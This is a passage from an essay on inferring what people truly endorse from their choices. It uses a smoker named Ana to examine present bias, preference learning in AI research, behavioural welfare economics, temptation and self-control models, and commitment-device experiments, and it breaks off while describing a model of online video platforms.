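To find the exact value of w, the analyst needs another kind of observation. Suppose the analyst charges Ana 1 unit for each cigarette, sometimes on the spot and sometimes on next month's bill. The first charge lowers tonight's sum by 1 and the second by only 0.5. The analyst can estimate both effects from how often she smokes, and the second divided by the first is w, provided that she feels each charge when she pays it. Under the softmax rule, a sum of 1 means that she smokes on about 73 evenings in 100, and a sum of −2 means that she plans to smoke on about 12. (These sums are rounded for simplicity; her actual 80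 evenings would need a sum of 1.39.) From these frequencies and a w of 0.5, the analyst can calculate an enjoyment of 6 and a cost of 10, the only pair that fits.

So present bias is identifiable given some assumptions, mainly that a cigarette is worth the same to Ana whenever she thinks about it. Without that assumption, she might give the future its full weight but have tastes that change with distance, so that a cigarette is worth 6 to her tonight and 3 next week, against a cost of 5 each time. The net values are again 1 and −2, but she has no bias to correct.

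Even an analyst who is sure that w is 0.5 needs a further assumption to call it an error, because the figures fit two accounts. In one, setting w to 1 corrects the error, and the result, 6 − 10 = −4, is what Ana really thinks of smoking. In the other, she sees clearly in the evening, and a week beforehand she fails to imagine how good a cigarette will be after dinner. Watson's preference for the cool moment favours the first account, and most people would probably agree with him about cigarettes, but that preference is a normative assumption. It also gives a doubtful result for New Year's Eve, when Ana smoked with an old friend and didn't regret it.

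### Working backwards from a detour

AI researchers have been inferring biases and preferences together for over a decade. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) starts from a case much like Ana's, in which someone smokes every day, regrets it and wishes to quit.

Their model uses *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k sets how steeply the value falls. If k is 1 and each step is a day, $110 tomorrow counts for only $55, so a person would take $100 now. But $110 in 31 days counts for about $3.44, more than the $3.23 for $100 in 30 days, so the same person would choose to wait for the $110. This is the same reversal as Ana's, except that the value falls along a smooth curve instead of in a single drop.

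People with this bias may or may not know they have it. A *naive* planner expects to keep her current preferences, while a *sophisticated* planner foresees that hers will change. Evans and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simulated person walking through a small grid of streets to lunch. The shortest way to a vegetarian café passes a doughnut shop, and doughnuts are especially tempting from close by. The naive walker takes this route and ends up in the doughnut shop. The sophisticated walker takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

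Their program works backwards from the observed route. It tries many combinations of preferences, beliefs about which places are open, strength of discounting, naivety and random error, and gives more weight to those that make the route more probable. If a walker heads for the café and ends up with doughnuts, she is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must prefer the café, or she wouldn't have set out for it, but not by much, or she would have kept walking.

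Over three lunches, the walker had doughnuts twice and took the long route to the café once. Even so, the program assigned a probability of 0.59 to her preferring the café. A model without the bias inferred that she preferred doughnuts and could account for the detour only as noise.

Evans and colleagues then asked people to interpret the same walks. In one experiment, 120 people who knew that the walker liked the café gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. People who didn't know this, and wrote their own explanations, more often thought that the walker was mistaken about which places were open or preferred one doughnut shop to another. Of 50 people who saw the three lunches, 54 per cent thought that she preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so this doesn't establish a majority, but it does show that many people don't infer preferences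 just by counting visits.

The inference depends on the detour, which is hard to explain unless the walker wanted to avoid something. A tally of Ana's evenings at the kitchen drawer contains no comparable evidence. The preference the program infers is also only the option with the higher total once the discounting is removed. Someone who gave in to the doughnuts and was delighted would get the same result as someone who gave in and was ashamed, as long as they had walked the same way.

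Some methods need a less detailed account of the error. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) deals with yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, in which a person's preferences show in how she weighs one kind of mistake against another. A surgeon, for instance, has to weigh needless operations against missed tumours. Nearly all surgeons decide clear-cut cases alike, so an observer learns more from doubtful ones. The paper gives conditions under which an observer can identify the trade-off exactly, even if the person decides suboptimally. But the observer identifies the trade-off she acts on, which may not be the one she endorses. If the surgeon operates too readily because she is afraid of being sued, and thinks less of herself for it, the trade-off the observer identifies still reflects that fear.

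### People who are still learning

A newcomer to a town may eat several bad lunches before he settles on a café. Abdel Sadek and colleagues analyse two models of such a learner, and what an observer can infer depends heavily on which model is correct.

In the first case, the newcomer's average shortfall, compared with always going to the best café, shrinks towards zero. He is called a *no-regret learner*, where "regret" means this shortfall. The observer can do well by always guessing that the best café is the one the newcomer visited most recently. If each lunch is worth between 0 and 1, someone who followed these guesses would lose at most 1 more over the whole period than the limit on the newcomer's own losses.

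The observer can't learn much else. Suppose the newcomer goes to the same one of three cafés every day. He may like all three equally, or he may like this one and get nothing from the others. He behaves identically in both cases, so no method of estimating the rewards can guarantee that its average error will shrink, however long the observer watches. If the café closed, the observer wouldn't know whether it mattered where the newcomer went instead.

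In the second model, the newcomer's estimates of the cafés approach the truth, and he chooses among them by the softmax rule, so how often he visits the worse ones shows how much worse they are. An observer who knows how noisy the choices are can estimate these differences from the logarithm of each café's share of visits, as in the fit that gave Ana a gap of 1.39. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a limit on the total error of this method. If the newcomer learns fast enough and keeps visiting every café, the observer's average error falls towards zero, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of visits. They leave other guarantees for this learner as conjectures, including one about how closely an observer can match his probabilities of choosing each café.

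Both models suit a newcomer looking for lunch. They assume that he receives the true reward each time he acts and that he learns to choose whatever rewards him most. Ana's years of smoking could fit these assumptions too. Over those years she has learned how well smoking relieves a craving, and she now goes to the drawer without hesitation. Someone who had watched her learn might estimate very accurately what had been rewarding her. By the models' standards she would no longer be making mistakes, but she might still wish she had never learned the habit.

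### Deleting the suspect choices

Economists faced a similar problem when experiments showed that people's choices change with seemingly irrelevant circumstances, such as which option comes first on a form. Economists who work on *behavioural welfare economics* try to work out what would make people better off when their choices conflict. Welfare differs from endorsement, but many of these economists say they want to respect people's own judgement of what is good for them, so we can ask how their methods would treat Ana.

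*Which choices merit deference?* (Ferreira, 2022) describes a method that B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed in 2009, which starts without any theory of error. They describe each choice by its menu and by an *ancillary condition*, a feature of the situation that may influence the choice but that the analyst considers irrelevant to welfare, such as how far ahead the person decides. They rank one option above another only if the person never picks the second when the first is available, under any ancillary condition.

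This rule can't rank Ana's options because she plans to abstain and then smokes. Even without the plans, the 80–20 split in her evenings would block a ranking. More data doesn't help, since a new observation can overturn a ranking but can't restore one.

Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow the analyst to delete *suspect* choices, those made when something impaired the person's ability to pay attention, process information or carry out the action she wanted. If the analyst deletes every choice Ana makes in the evening, only her plans are left, and abstaining ranks highest. But he needs grounds for deleting those choices, and Ana was paying attention and knew the facts. He could say that she failed to carry out the action she wanted, but only if he has already decided which action that was.

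Fumagalli (2025) explains in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* that Bernheim later defined mistakes more narrowly. A choice is now a mistake only if it rests on an understanding of the options that conflicts with the information the person has, and she would have chosen differently without that confusion. Picking up the wrong packet in the dark is a mistake of this kind, but Ana's choice is not, because she knows what she is lighting. This definition is no longer circular, but it doesn't cover weakness of will.

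### An agent nobody has observed

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to the approach of removing errors until consistent preferences remain. They argue that this approach treats each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts the agent's decisions. Economists have described the shell in detail, but they have not explained in psychological terms how the agent inside reasons or why its preferences should be consistent.

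Often it isn't clear which choice is the mistake. In one experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, people who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while people who had just been given the mug wanted $7.12 to part with it. Being handed a mug seems a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, but we still can't tell whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

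They also imagine a man called Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria according to which is more prominently displayed. SuperReasoner is just like Joe, except that he has unlimited intelligence, memory, information and self-control. He would ignore the display if his reasoning showed that one of the two was better. But considerations of health and pleasure may not settle which is better, and then he could follow his inclination to take whatever is at the front without making an error in reasoning. In that case, removing all of Joe's errors would not uncover a stable preference, because he doesn't have one.

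Ana is a harder case for the critics, since she does have a view about smoking. Infante and colleagues partly concede this, allowing that it may be reasonable to model drug users who repeatedly try to quit as having a far-sighted system and an impulsive one. Nobody has to invent an inner agent to explain Ana's wish to quit, because she says she wants to. But then the analyst knows which of her choices to correct only because she has told him.

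Another of their arguments applies to present bias. Some economists correct people's choices between gambles by replacing the decision weights that best fit those choices with the actual probabilities, as if people had misjudged them. Infante and colleagues reply that someone who has just heard that a chance is 1 per cent will, if asked, say that it is 1 per cent. The weights describe what people choose, and nobody has shown that a false belief produces them. Similarly, Ana chooses *as if* next month's cough would be half as bad as one today, but if asked, she would presumably say that it will be just as bad. The 0.5 summarises her behaviour without identifying a mistake in her reasoning.

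They suggest a more modest alternative, *regularisation*, which means tidying conflicting data to fit a model somebody needs to use, without claiming to have discovered what the person truly prefers. They compare it to a model of unemployment that gives every job seeker one home, although some have two and others have none. On this basis, a clinic could plan Ana's treatment with the weight set to 1, but it would be wrong to tell her that the calculation had revealed her real preference.

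The phrase "preference purification" comes from Hausman, who doesn't hold quite the view that Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden attack. He thinks that satisfying a person's preferences, however well informed and rational they are, is at most evidence of her well-being and never what it consists in. In *'On the Econ within'* (2016), a reply to Hausman, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the approach.

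Defenders of purification have since tried to do without the inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* argues that purification requires only structural rationality, which is roughly having attitudes that fit together, and not procedural rationality, which is roughly reasoning well. Fumagalli also defends the view that welfare is the satisfaction of informed preferences. An analyst can check whether a person's preference rests on accurate information and is consistent with their other preferences without assuming an inner agent who reasons perfectly. Fumagalli adds that people who learn that their preferences are circular are often willing to revise them, and that even conflicting choices can limit the range of values an analyst should consider. If one person valued the mug at $3.12 on some occasions and at $7.12 on others, an analyst could still conclude that it was worth somewhere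 between those amounts to that person.

This seems a good answer to the charge that purification depends on an imaginary agent. It doesn't help with Ana, because she could become consistent either by keeping to her plans and never smoking, or by giving up making them and smoking every night. A defender could also require people to do what they judge best, which would rule out smoking every night if she judges abstaining best. But to apply that requirement, the analyst must already know her judgement.

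### Consistent and still disowned

Ferreira doubts that inconsistency is a good test, because people may stand behind choices that conflict. In an example based on a real experiment, Norah chooses an apple for the following week, but when the week is up and she can choose again, she takes a Snickers bar. An analyst who trusts only uncontradicted choices can't say which is better for her. One who trusts only deliberate choices will say the apple, assuming she was thinking more carefully a week ahead. But suppose Norah looks back on both choices and says she would want to take the Snickers again. Ferreira calls a choice *confirmed* when the person would want to repeat it at the time of the evaluation, and by this standard the Snickers is better for her.

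A student may be content to watch television and put off revising. A diner who used to order pork chops and now orders the vegetarian roast has changed her mind about eating animals, and her earlier orders are no reason to doubt her present ones. An analyst who treated every conflict as a lapse would correct people who had nothing to regret.

Ferreira also describes the opposite case, in which a person's choices never conflict but she disowns them anyway. Norah is now a smoker. In good health she gets 2 from smoking and 1 from abstaining, and in poor health she gets 0 and −1. Smoking is better by 1 in either case, and she wrongly believes that it won't affect her health, so she always smokes. Her health declines and she ends up with 0, when she could have stayed healthy and had 1 by abstaining. She then says that she would like to quit. Ferreira concludes that an observer should withhold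 judgement on whether smoking is better for her, and that a government should leave cigarettes legal and offer free consultations to smokers like her. In official figures from 2019, more than half of smokers in Great Britain said that they wanted to quit.

Norah was wrong about her health, so better information might have changed what she did. But a smoker could be right about everything. Suppose the later harm from Ana's cigarette is 5, not 10, and she knows it. Smoking tonight is worth 6 − 2.5 = 3.5 to her. Viewed a week ahead, it is worth 0.5 × (6 − 5) = 0.5, and with the bias removed, it is worth 6 − 5 = 1. All three values are positive, so she smokes tonight, plans to smoke next week, and would smoke even if she gave the future its full weight. When she packs for a holiday, she brings enough cigarettes for every evening because she knows the craving would otherwise spoil the trip.

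This Ana has made no mistake that any of these methods could correct. But the 6 may consist entirely of relief from a craving that she sees no value in and may wish she had never had. Correcting for present bias changes the weight on the 5 but leaves the 6 unchanged.

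## Using choices that restrict later choices

The Ana who packs cigarettes for her holiday makes no mistake that an analyst could correct, but she might gladly take a pill that permanently removed her craving. A contented smoker would have little reason to take it. Even if the two women behaved identically at the kitchen drawer in the evenings, an analyst could tell them apart by whether they took the pill.

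Choices about one's own later choices are probably the best behavioural evidence of what a person endorses. When Ana decides in the morning whether to keep cigarettes in the house, usually before the craving has started, she is choosing what she will be able to do later. People sometimes pay to restrict their later choices, so an observer needn't rely only on what they say.

### A pill for the craving

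The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that economists usually think of people as ranking bundles of goods, while most philosophers think of them as ranking propositions. Richard Jeffrey's "Preference among Preferences" (1974) uses the second view. "Ana smokes tonight" and "Ana prefers smoking to abstaining" are both propositions, so if Ana can rank the first kind, she can also rank the second. She can therefore prefer smoking while preferring that she preferred abstaining, without contradicting herself.

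In "Rational Fools" (1977), Amartya Sen proposed ranking preference rankings themselves. Ana could rank the six possible orderings of smoking, gum and abstaining by how much she would like each to be her own. Her actual ordering, with smoking first and abstaining last, might come at the bottom. Sen wanted to make room for moral judgements that a single ranking can't express. For example, someone may think that more generous preferences would be better than her present ones, and that her present ones are better than a complete egoist's.

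To discover such a ranking from choices, an observer would have to let people choose their preferences, as the pill does. But Ana might take the pill only because cravings are unpleasant, and a smoker who sees nothing wrong with smoking might take it for the same reason. The observer could learn more by offering her a choice between two other pills. One makes the craving painless but leaves her smoking as often as before. The other leaves the craving as unpleasant as ever but stops her from acting on it. If she picks the second, she probably cares about more than her comfort.

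The combination of preferences Jeffrey describes raises a more general form of the puzzle about the heroin addict's desire for health. If Ana prefers smoking to abstaining, all things considered, keeping that preference leads to the outcome she ranks higher, so it seems she should prefer to keep it.

The argument works if the ranking that drives Ana's choices in the evening is also her view of how her evenings should go. If the two rankings differ, the argument fails, and an observer needs choices that depend more on one than on the other.

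### Paying for a shorter menu

People sometimes restrict their own later choices, for example by keeping cigarettes out of the house. In *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001), Gul and Pesendorfer, who later wrote that standard economics doesn't address mental processes, worked out what such precautions can reveal. They describe someone who decides in the morning where to have lunch. She isn't hungry yet and prefers a vegetarian dish, but she knows that by lunchtime she will crave a hamburger. She may choose a vegetarian restaurant so that hamburgers aren't on the menu. If she can't, she may still order the vegetarian dish, but resisting the hamburger will take some effort.

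In their model, each option has two scores. The first, u, gives the person's ranking of the options when she can commit herself to one of them in advance. The second, v, measures how strongly each option tempts her when it is available. Once she has a menu in front of her, she picks the option with the highest u + v. In advance, a menu is worth

max(u + v) − max(v)

where each maximum is taken over the options on that menu. If she picks the most tempting option, its v cancels out and the menu is worth that option's u. If she picks something else, the menu is worth the u of what she picks minus the difference in temptation between the two. Gul and Pesendorfer interpret this difference as the cost of self-control.

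Suppose that for Ana, abstaining has a u of 4 and a v of 0, while smoking has a u of 1 and a v of 2. If she can do either, abstaining scores 4 and smoking scores 3, so she abstains. But the menu with both options is worth only 4 − 2 = 2 to her, because resisting temptation takes away 2. A menu with only abstaining is worth 4, so she would give up as much as 2 to remove an option she wasn't going to take. If a stronger craving raises smoking's v to 5, its total is 6, so she smokes, and the value of the menu with both options falls to 6 − 5 = 1. The table also includes a contented smoker, who feels no temptation and gives smoking a u of 6.

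| | Ana, weaker craving | Ana, stronger craving | Contented smoker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth of abstaining only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Worth of smoking only | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Worth of having both | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| What she does with both | Abstains | Smokes | Smokes |

The last two columns show that choices between menus reveal u and v separately, while choices from a menu depend only on their sum. For both women, u + v is 4 for abstaining and 6 for smoking, so both choose to smoke at the drawer. But Ana would pay up to 3 to have the cigarettes taken away, while the contented smoker would pay up to 2 to keep them.

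We can check this by calculating the pull from the values of the menus. When the craving is weaker, the menu with only abstaining is worth 4 and the menu with both options is worth 2, so the pull is 2. When the craving is stronger, the menu with both options is worth the same as the menu with only smoking, so the analyst learns only that the pull is at least 3, enough to make her give in. To measure it, the analyst could offer her a reward for abstaining that she values at 3. Abstaining then scores 7 and smoking scores 6, so she resists, and the menu with both options is worth 7 − 5 = 2. The menu with only abstaining is now worth 7, so the analyst can calculate the pull as 7 − 2 = 5.

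We can account for Ana's 100 evenings by supposing that her craving is strong on 80 and weak on 20. If she must decide before she knows how strong the craving will be, a drawer with cigarettes in it is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 on average. She would give up as much as 2.8 an evening to have it emptied.

Someone who knows she has present bias would also pay to have the drawer emptied, but only because she expected to smoke. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, a person's preferences don't change between morning and evening, and she may pay even if she is certain she will resist. They conclude that removing a temptation makes her unambiguously better off, whereas in models that divide a person into a morning self and an evening self, the evening self loses something.

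That conclusion depends on treating u as the measure of how well off she is. The mathematics shows only that u is her ranking when she can commit herself, not that she is right to rank smoking so low in the morning. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies to menu choices, since paying for an empty drawer is also behaviour. Menus help an observer who has already assumed that people roughly pursue what they value when they choose in advance.

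### What the formula leaves out

Gul and Pesendorfer derive the formula from assumptions about how a person ranks menus. The distinctive assumption, *set betweenness*, is that when two menus are combined, the result can't be better than the better menu or worse than the worse one. This follows if an option she doesn't choose can never make her better off, and if only the most tempting such option affects her.

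People could reasonably violate set betweenness. Ana might cope with cigarettes in the kitchen or with an open bottle of wine, but find an evening with both harder than an evening with either one. Someone else might prefer having no choice but to smoke over having a choice and smoking anyway, because then she would feel guilty. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that temptation might accumulate or vary at random, and say they exclude such possibilities to stay close to the standard model of choice. Lipman and Rustichini, writing with Eddie Dekel, object that set betweenness rules out plausible forms of temptation, including some that may matter in applications, and propose weaker assumptions instead.

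The formula also can't describe someone who wants to keep her options open. Ana may want to abstain on most evenings but still have cigarettes in the house in case an old friend visits on New Year's Eve. She might then rank having both options, smoking and abstaining, above having either one alone.

The most serious omission for our purposes is craving for an option that isn't on the menu. In the model, such an option doesn't tempt the Ana who packs for her holiday, so emptying the drawer does as much good as the pill. Some temptations do work this way, and a person may not think of cake until she sees it. But a nicotine craving continues even when the drawer is empty. This Ana would spend an evening without cigarettes craving them, so she ranks a menu of only smoking above a menu of only abstaining. Under the model, that ranking means smoking has a higher u than abstaining, so she looks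 like a contented smoker. She would take the pill but refuse the empty drawer, and an analyst who could offer her only menus would never learn that she wants to be rid of the craving.

### Choosing ahead without being bound

Many choices made in advance don't restrict later ones. Customers of Quickflix, an Australian company that posted DVDs to people's homes, kept a list of films they wanted to see. On its most popular plan, they could have three DVDs at a time and keep them as long as they liked, so they chose what to rent days before they chose what to watch.

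*Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2009) examined whether people put off watching films they thought they ought to see, using 101,545 rentals by 4,474 of these customers over four months. In an earlier project, 145 volunteers had rated films as things they *should* watch, for some lasting benefit, and as things they *wanted* to watch, for immediate enjoyment. Milkman and colleagues used the ratings of 500 films to estimate scores for the others in the catalogue. *Kokoda Front Line*, an Oscar-winning war documentary from 1942, had the highest "should" score. Milkman and colleagues estimated that a customer would keep it about a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*.

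Milkman and colleagues also counted how often customers who rented two films in a row returned the second before the first. This happened in 13.3 per cent of pairs when the first film was more of a "should" film than the second, and in 11.3 per cent when it was less of a "should" film. The difference was 1.3 percentage points after adjusting for the customer and the length of the films. The effect is small, but they point out that they probably underestimate it, because some customers must have finished the first film before the second arrived.

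These customers ranked films differently for later than for tonight, but that doesn't show which ranking they endorsed. American volunteers rated the films, and the customers may have disagreed with them about which were worth watching. A customer who leaves a documentary on the shelf may also be waiting for an evening when she is less tired.

Milkman and colleagues found that customers held on to "should" films for less extra time as they gained experience, and suggest that people learn about their present bias and curb it. Some customers may have learned to watch documentaries sooner, but others may have learned not to order the ones they would never feel like watching, correcting the advance choice to fit the later one.

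These customers could change their minds later, so they lost very little by choosing in advance. Someone who gives up an option, or pays to have it removed, has more reason to be sure she wants it gone.

### Paying to avoid a story

Gul and Pesendorfer's model makes the strange prediction that people will pay to remove temptations they expect to resist. To test this, a researcher has to see whether people who asked for a restriction but didn't get it resist the temptation. Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, ran such a test with 120 people in a laboratory at New York University.

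The experiment tempted participants with gossip. Each participant wrote down an incredible or strange event from their own life, and an assistant chose the most entertaining story. The experimenter opened an envelope in front of everyone, glanced at the story inside and looked surprised. Participants then learned that they would spend up to an hour watching a four-digit number that changed every second. Five times, without warning, they would have to enter the last number they had seen, earning $2 for each correct answer. Anyone who read the story during the task would be paid for only four of the five answers.

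Before starting the task, participants ranked three arrangements: having no access to the story, being certain to get it, and being free to decide during the task. They could also give up small amounts of money or time to get an arrangement they had ranked higher. Half the time, participants were free to decide during the task regardless of their ranking. The other half of the time, a lottery favoured the arrangements they had ranked higher.

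Forty-three people, or 36 per cent, ranked having no access first, having the choice second and being certain to get the story last. If participants had picked rankings at random, about 8 per cent would have given this one. Counting only people whose willingness to pay supported this ranking lowered the share to 23 per cent. Just 2.5 per cent gave the ranking that fits someone with present bias who is sure she will give in, which places having the choice no higher than being certain to get the story.

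The 43 expected to resist reading the story. Only one of them guessed that another person with the same ranking would read it if given the choice. Of the 27 who got the choice, one read it, compared with a quarter of the other participants who had the choice.

Another theory can explain the same ranking. Someone who expects to feel no temptation on some days and to give in completely on others would also prefer losing the option to having it, and having it to being stuck with the temptation, even though she never has to make an effort to resist. Toussaert argues that this theory fits the data poorly, because the chance of giving in would have to be close to zero. It also implies that people who think they are more likely to read the story will pay more to avoid it, and they didn't. The amount depended more on their curiosity. Those who were interested in the story would give up 20 cents on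 average to lose access to it, and the others 7 cents.

Resisting the story may also have hurt people's performance. Among people with no access to the story, 52 per cent got all five numbers right, compared with 32 per cent of those who could read it at any time. Toussaert warns that the study was too small to measure such a difference reliably. If the effect is real, a ban on smoking in bars could help even people who have already quit and never relapse, because they would no longer have to resist the temptation to smoke there.

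Raio and Glimcher (2021) used the same idea to measure the cost of self-control. Across five studies, they found that people would pay to avoid temptation, and the amount seemed to depend on incentives, stress and how much the intensity of the temptation varied.

So people sometimes pay to remove an option they would have refused, and their choices between menus can reveal a temptation they never give in to. But the participants' reasons for avoiding the story may have had little to do with endorsement. The task paid $2 for each correct answer, and someone who thinks curiosity about other people is healthy could still want the story unavailable until she had earned her money. The u in the formula includes any reason for wanting an option gone, including a payment.

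### Staking money on quitting

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, ran a harder test, with larger stakes and a real addiction. They worked with a bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao. Bank staff approached smokers in the street and offered some of them, chosen at random, an account that paid no interest and allowed no withdrawals for six months. At the end, the smokers who had opened accounts took a urine test for traces of nicotine. If they passed, they got their money back. Otherwise, the bank gave it to charity.

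Of the 781 smokers who received the offer, 83 (11 per cent) signed. They built up an average balance of about 550 pesos ($11), roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes in six months and about a fifth of a month's income.

The offer helped some people quit. A year after the first meeting, when nobody had money at stake, the researchers tested everyone they could find at a day or two's notice. In a comparison group, between 9 and 15 per cent passed, depending on how one counts people who weren't tested. The pass rate was 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points higher among smokers who had received the offer. But 66 per cent of those who signed failed to quit and lost their deposits.

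If Ana signed, that would be some evidence that she wants to stop smoking. People who signed were more likely than those who declined to want to stop immediately (29 per cent against 16 per cent) and to expect to quit within six months (74 per cent against 48 per cent). But some may have signed because it was awkward to refuse a stranger in the street who had just asked about their smoking and handed them a leaflet about its dangers.

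A bank employee also visited most clients every week to collect deposits, which Giné and colleagues think may have put some pressure on them to quit. About 12 per cent of smokers signed when the offer included these visits, and 4 per cent when it didn't. The comparison is imperfect because every offer in one of the two towns included the visits. The visits also saved people a trip to the bank. One smoker may sign because she wants someone who will be disappointed in her if she smokes, and another may sign to please the visitor, but both would appear in the bank's records as clients.

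Refusing the account is even harder to interpret. Among the smokers who declined it, 72 per cent said they wanted to stop smoking at some point in their lives. If they meant it, an observer who took refusal as contentment with smoking would have misjudged most of them.

Gul and Pesendorfer's formula suggests why Ana might refuse such an account even if she endorses abstaining. Suppose her craving has a strength of 5, and smoking would now lose her a deposit worth 3 to her. The u of smoking falls from 1 to −2, and its total falls from 6 to 3. Abstaining still scores 4, so she abstains and keeps her money. But the evening is now worth 4 − 5 = −1 to her, whereas without the account it was worth 1. The deposit gets her to resist the craving without weakening it, and the effort of resisting outweighs the benefit of abstaining. According to the formula, a pure penalty can never make an evening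 better, because it lowers the u of smoking and leaves its v unchanged.

A present-biased planner would welcome the same deposit if resisting took her no effort, since it would get her an evening worth 4 instead of one worth 1. Real smokers may also expect the craving to fade after a few weeks, which could make the account worth signing even if resisting is hard at first. So Ana's answer depends on how much effort resisting takes and how long she thinks she will need to make it, as well as on whether she endorses abstaining.

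### Contracts for more and for less

If people sign commitment contracts because they want help doing what they endorse, they shouldn't also sign contracts that push them the other way. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022), in *Who Chooses Commitment*, tested this in an experiment on gym attendance with 1,248 people. They offered some contracts that penalised people for going to the gym too little, with no financial benefit for going more, and others that penalised people for going too much.

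Many people signed contracts to exercise more, and they did exercise more as a result. But about half of them also signed contracts to exercise less. It is hard to think of an aim that would explain both decisions. Someone who overdoes exercise might want to cut down, but then she has no use for a contract that makes her exercise more.

Carrera and colleagues attribute much of this to people valuing the contracts imprecisely. Someone who isn't sure what a contract is worth to her will sometimes sign one she would be better off without. People may also sign because an experimenter offers the contract, or because signing a contract about exercise feels like a good deed whatever it requires. All of these would lead many people to sign even if they felt no conflict about going to the gym.

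The result casts doubt on any study that offers a restriction in only one direction, including the one in the Philippines. Before taking Ana's willingness to pay for an empty drawer as evidence that she endorses abstaining, an observer could ask whether she would also agree to pay a penalty for each evening she *didn't* smoke. If she would agree to both, her willingness to pay for the empty drawer is poor evidence that she endorses abstaining. It is stronger evidence if she refuses the penalty.

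Toussaert's participants did better by a similar standard. They ranked three arrangements: certainly getting the story, certainly avoiding it, and having the choice. Among those who ranked having the choice strictly second, 43 ranked avoiding the story first and 5 ranked getting it first. Because each participant gave a single ranking, nobody could ask for opposite restrictions at the same time. A forced ranking can hide confusion that separate offers would reveal, but random answers wouldn't have produced such a lopsided result.

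### Why people leave themselves free

Standard theory implies that people with self-control problems will want commitment if they know about those problems and will see no need for it if they don't. If Ana is overconfident, she thinks every evening that she will leave the cigarettes alone tomorrow, so she won't pay to have them removed. She may still endorse abstaining as firmly as anyone who commits to it.

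But making people more aware of the problem doesn't always make them more willing to restrict their later choices. When Carrera and colleagues gave people information that made them more aware of how their behaviour departed from their plans, fewer of them wanted the contracts. This makes sense if they had expected a penalty to get them to the gym and now realised that they would probably stay at home and pay it. Similarly, if Ana had already failed nine times, she might turn down the bank's account because she expects to lose her deposit.

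People who ask for commitment are often those who seem to need it least. Toussaert mentions a field experiment in which employees who committed to going to the gym more often were more likely to be regular visitors already. In another, people who committed to food they had chosen in advance were less likely to have switched to something unhealthier on earlier occasions. Other studies found that people with less consistent choices were somewhat more likely to want commitment, so the pattern isn't general. Still, an observer who looked for endorsement only among people who restrict themselves would tend to find people who already act on what they endorse, and could miss people in Ana's position.

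People's willingness to commit themselves also depends on the price. In an experiment that Toussaert cites, 59 per cent of people chose to commit themselves when it was free, but almost nobody did at a price of 25 cents. Those who chose free commitment may have had only a slight preference for it, or they may have thought it unfair to pay for having fewer options. Toussaert's own participants were more willing to pay, and they were about as willing to give up money as to work extra minutes.

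Ana might also refuse because of what she endorses. Suppose she wants to be someone who can have cigarettes in the house and not smoke them. She can't do that with an empty drawer, so she keeps the cigarettes, and usually smokes them. In Frankfurt's terms, she wants her desire not to smoke to be stronger than her desire to smoke, and removing the temptation wouldn't achieve that. The formula would misdescribe her, because an option she doesn't take can make her evening better. The full drawer doesn't show that she is content to smoke.

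### Disowning the lock

Suppose none of these problems arises. Ana pays for a lock on the drawer, in private, with nobody encouraging her. She understands what she is buying, and she would refuse a contract that made her smoke. This is good evidence that, when she bought the lock, she wanted not to smoke later. But that is still only another want, and she may not endorse it.

She may have bought the lock one morning when she felt ashamed of smoking, because of an upbringing whose view of smoking she doesn't endorse. By summer she may see buying the lock as she now sees the craving, as a passing impulse. The earlier choice doesn't gain authority just because it restricts the later one, just as a desire doesn't gain authority just because it is about another desire.

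Huckleberry Finn comes close to binding himself in this way when he writes a letter telling the woman who owned Jim where Jim is. He feels much better after writing it, but then he thinks about Jim and tears it up. If he had posted the letter in the first few minutes, he would have made exactly the kind of choice this method looks for, a deliberate one made in advance so that his sympathy for Jim couldn't interfere. An observer who treated that choice as conclusive evidence of what Huck endorsed would have learned what he thought he ought to do, but missed the unwillingness to betray Jim that he discovered while he could still change his mind.

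Ana's behavior after the lock is fitted can help show whether she endorses the restriction. If she renews the lock every few months, is glad of it on the evenings when she tries the drawer, and takes it with her when she moves house, her choice is hard to explain as a passing mood. If she buys a lock every January and breaks it open every February, she has two conflicting wants about what she should be free to do, and her payments don't show which one she endorses.

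## Separating temptation from value in data from online platforms

Few people buy a lock or sign a commitment contract, but most make many small choices on their phones every day, and companies record those choices. Suppose Ana also watches short videos in the evenings. The app's company knows which videos she finishes, when she stops and when she next opens the app. If it wanted to show her only videos she would be glad to have watched, it would face the same problem as the observer at the kitchen drawer. A video can hold her attention because she values it or because she finds it hard to stop.

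More data of the same kind wouldn't help much, but the company can also record what she picks, how she rates it and when she comes back. Temptation may affect some of these more than others.

### One more video

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare an online platform to a party host who notices that a guest has nearly emptied a bowl of crisps. The guest may want more crisps, or may be hoping someone will take the bowl away.

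They model a user as two systems. The impulsive system reacts to the video that has just played, and if the video appeals to it, she goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise the reflective system decides whether to continue. It also decides whether she opens the app in the first place. Four numbers describe what happens:

- v is the average value, to the reflective system, of a video Ana still wants to watch.
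- W is the value of what she could be doing instead during that time.
- q is the probability, after each video, that she still wants another on reflection.
- p is the probability that a video appeals to her impulsive system and so carries her on to the next. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's *moreishness*, after the British word for food that is hard to stop eating.

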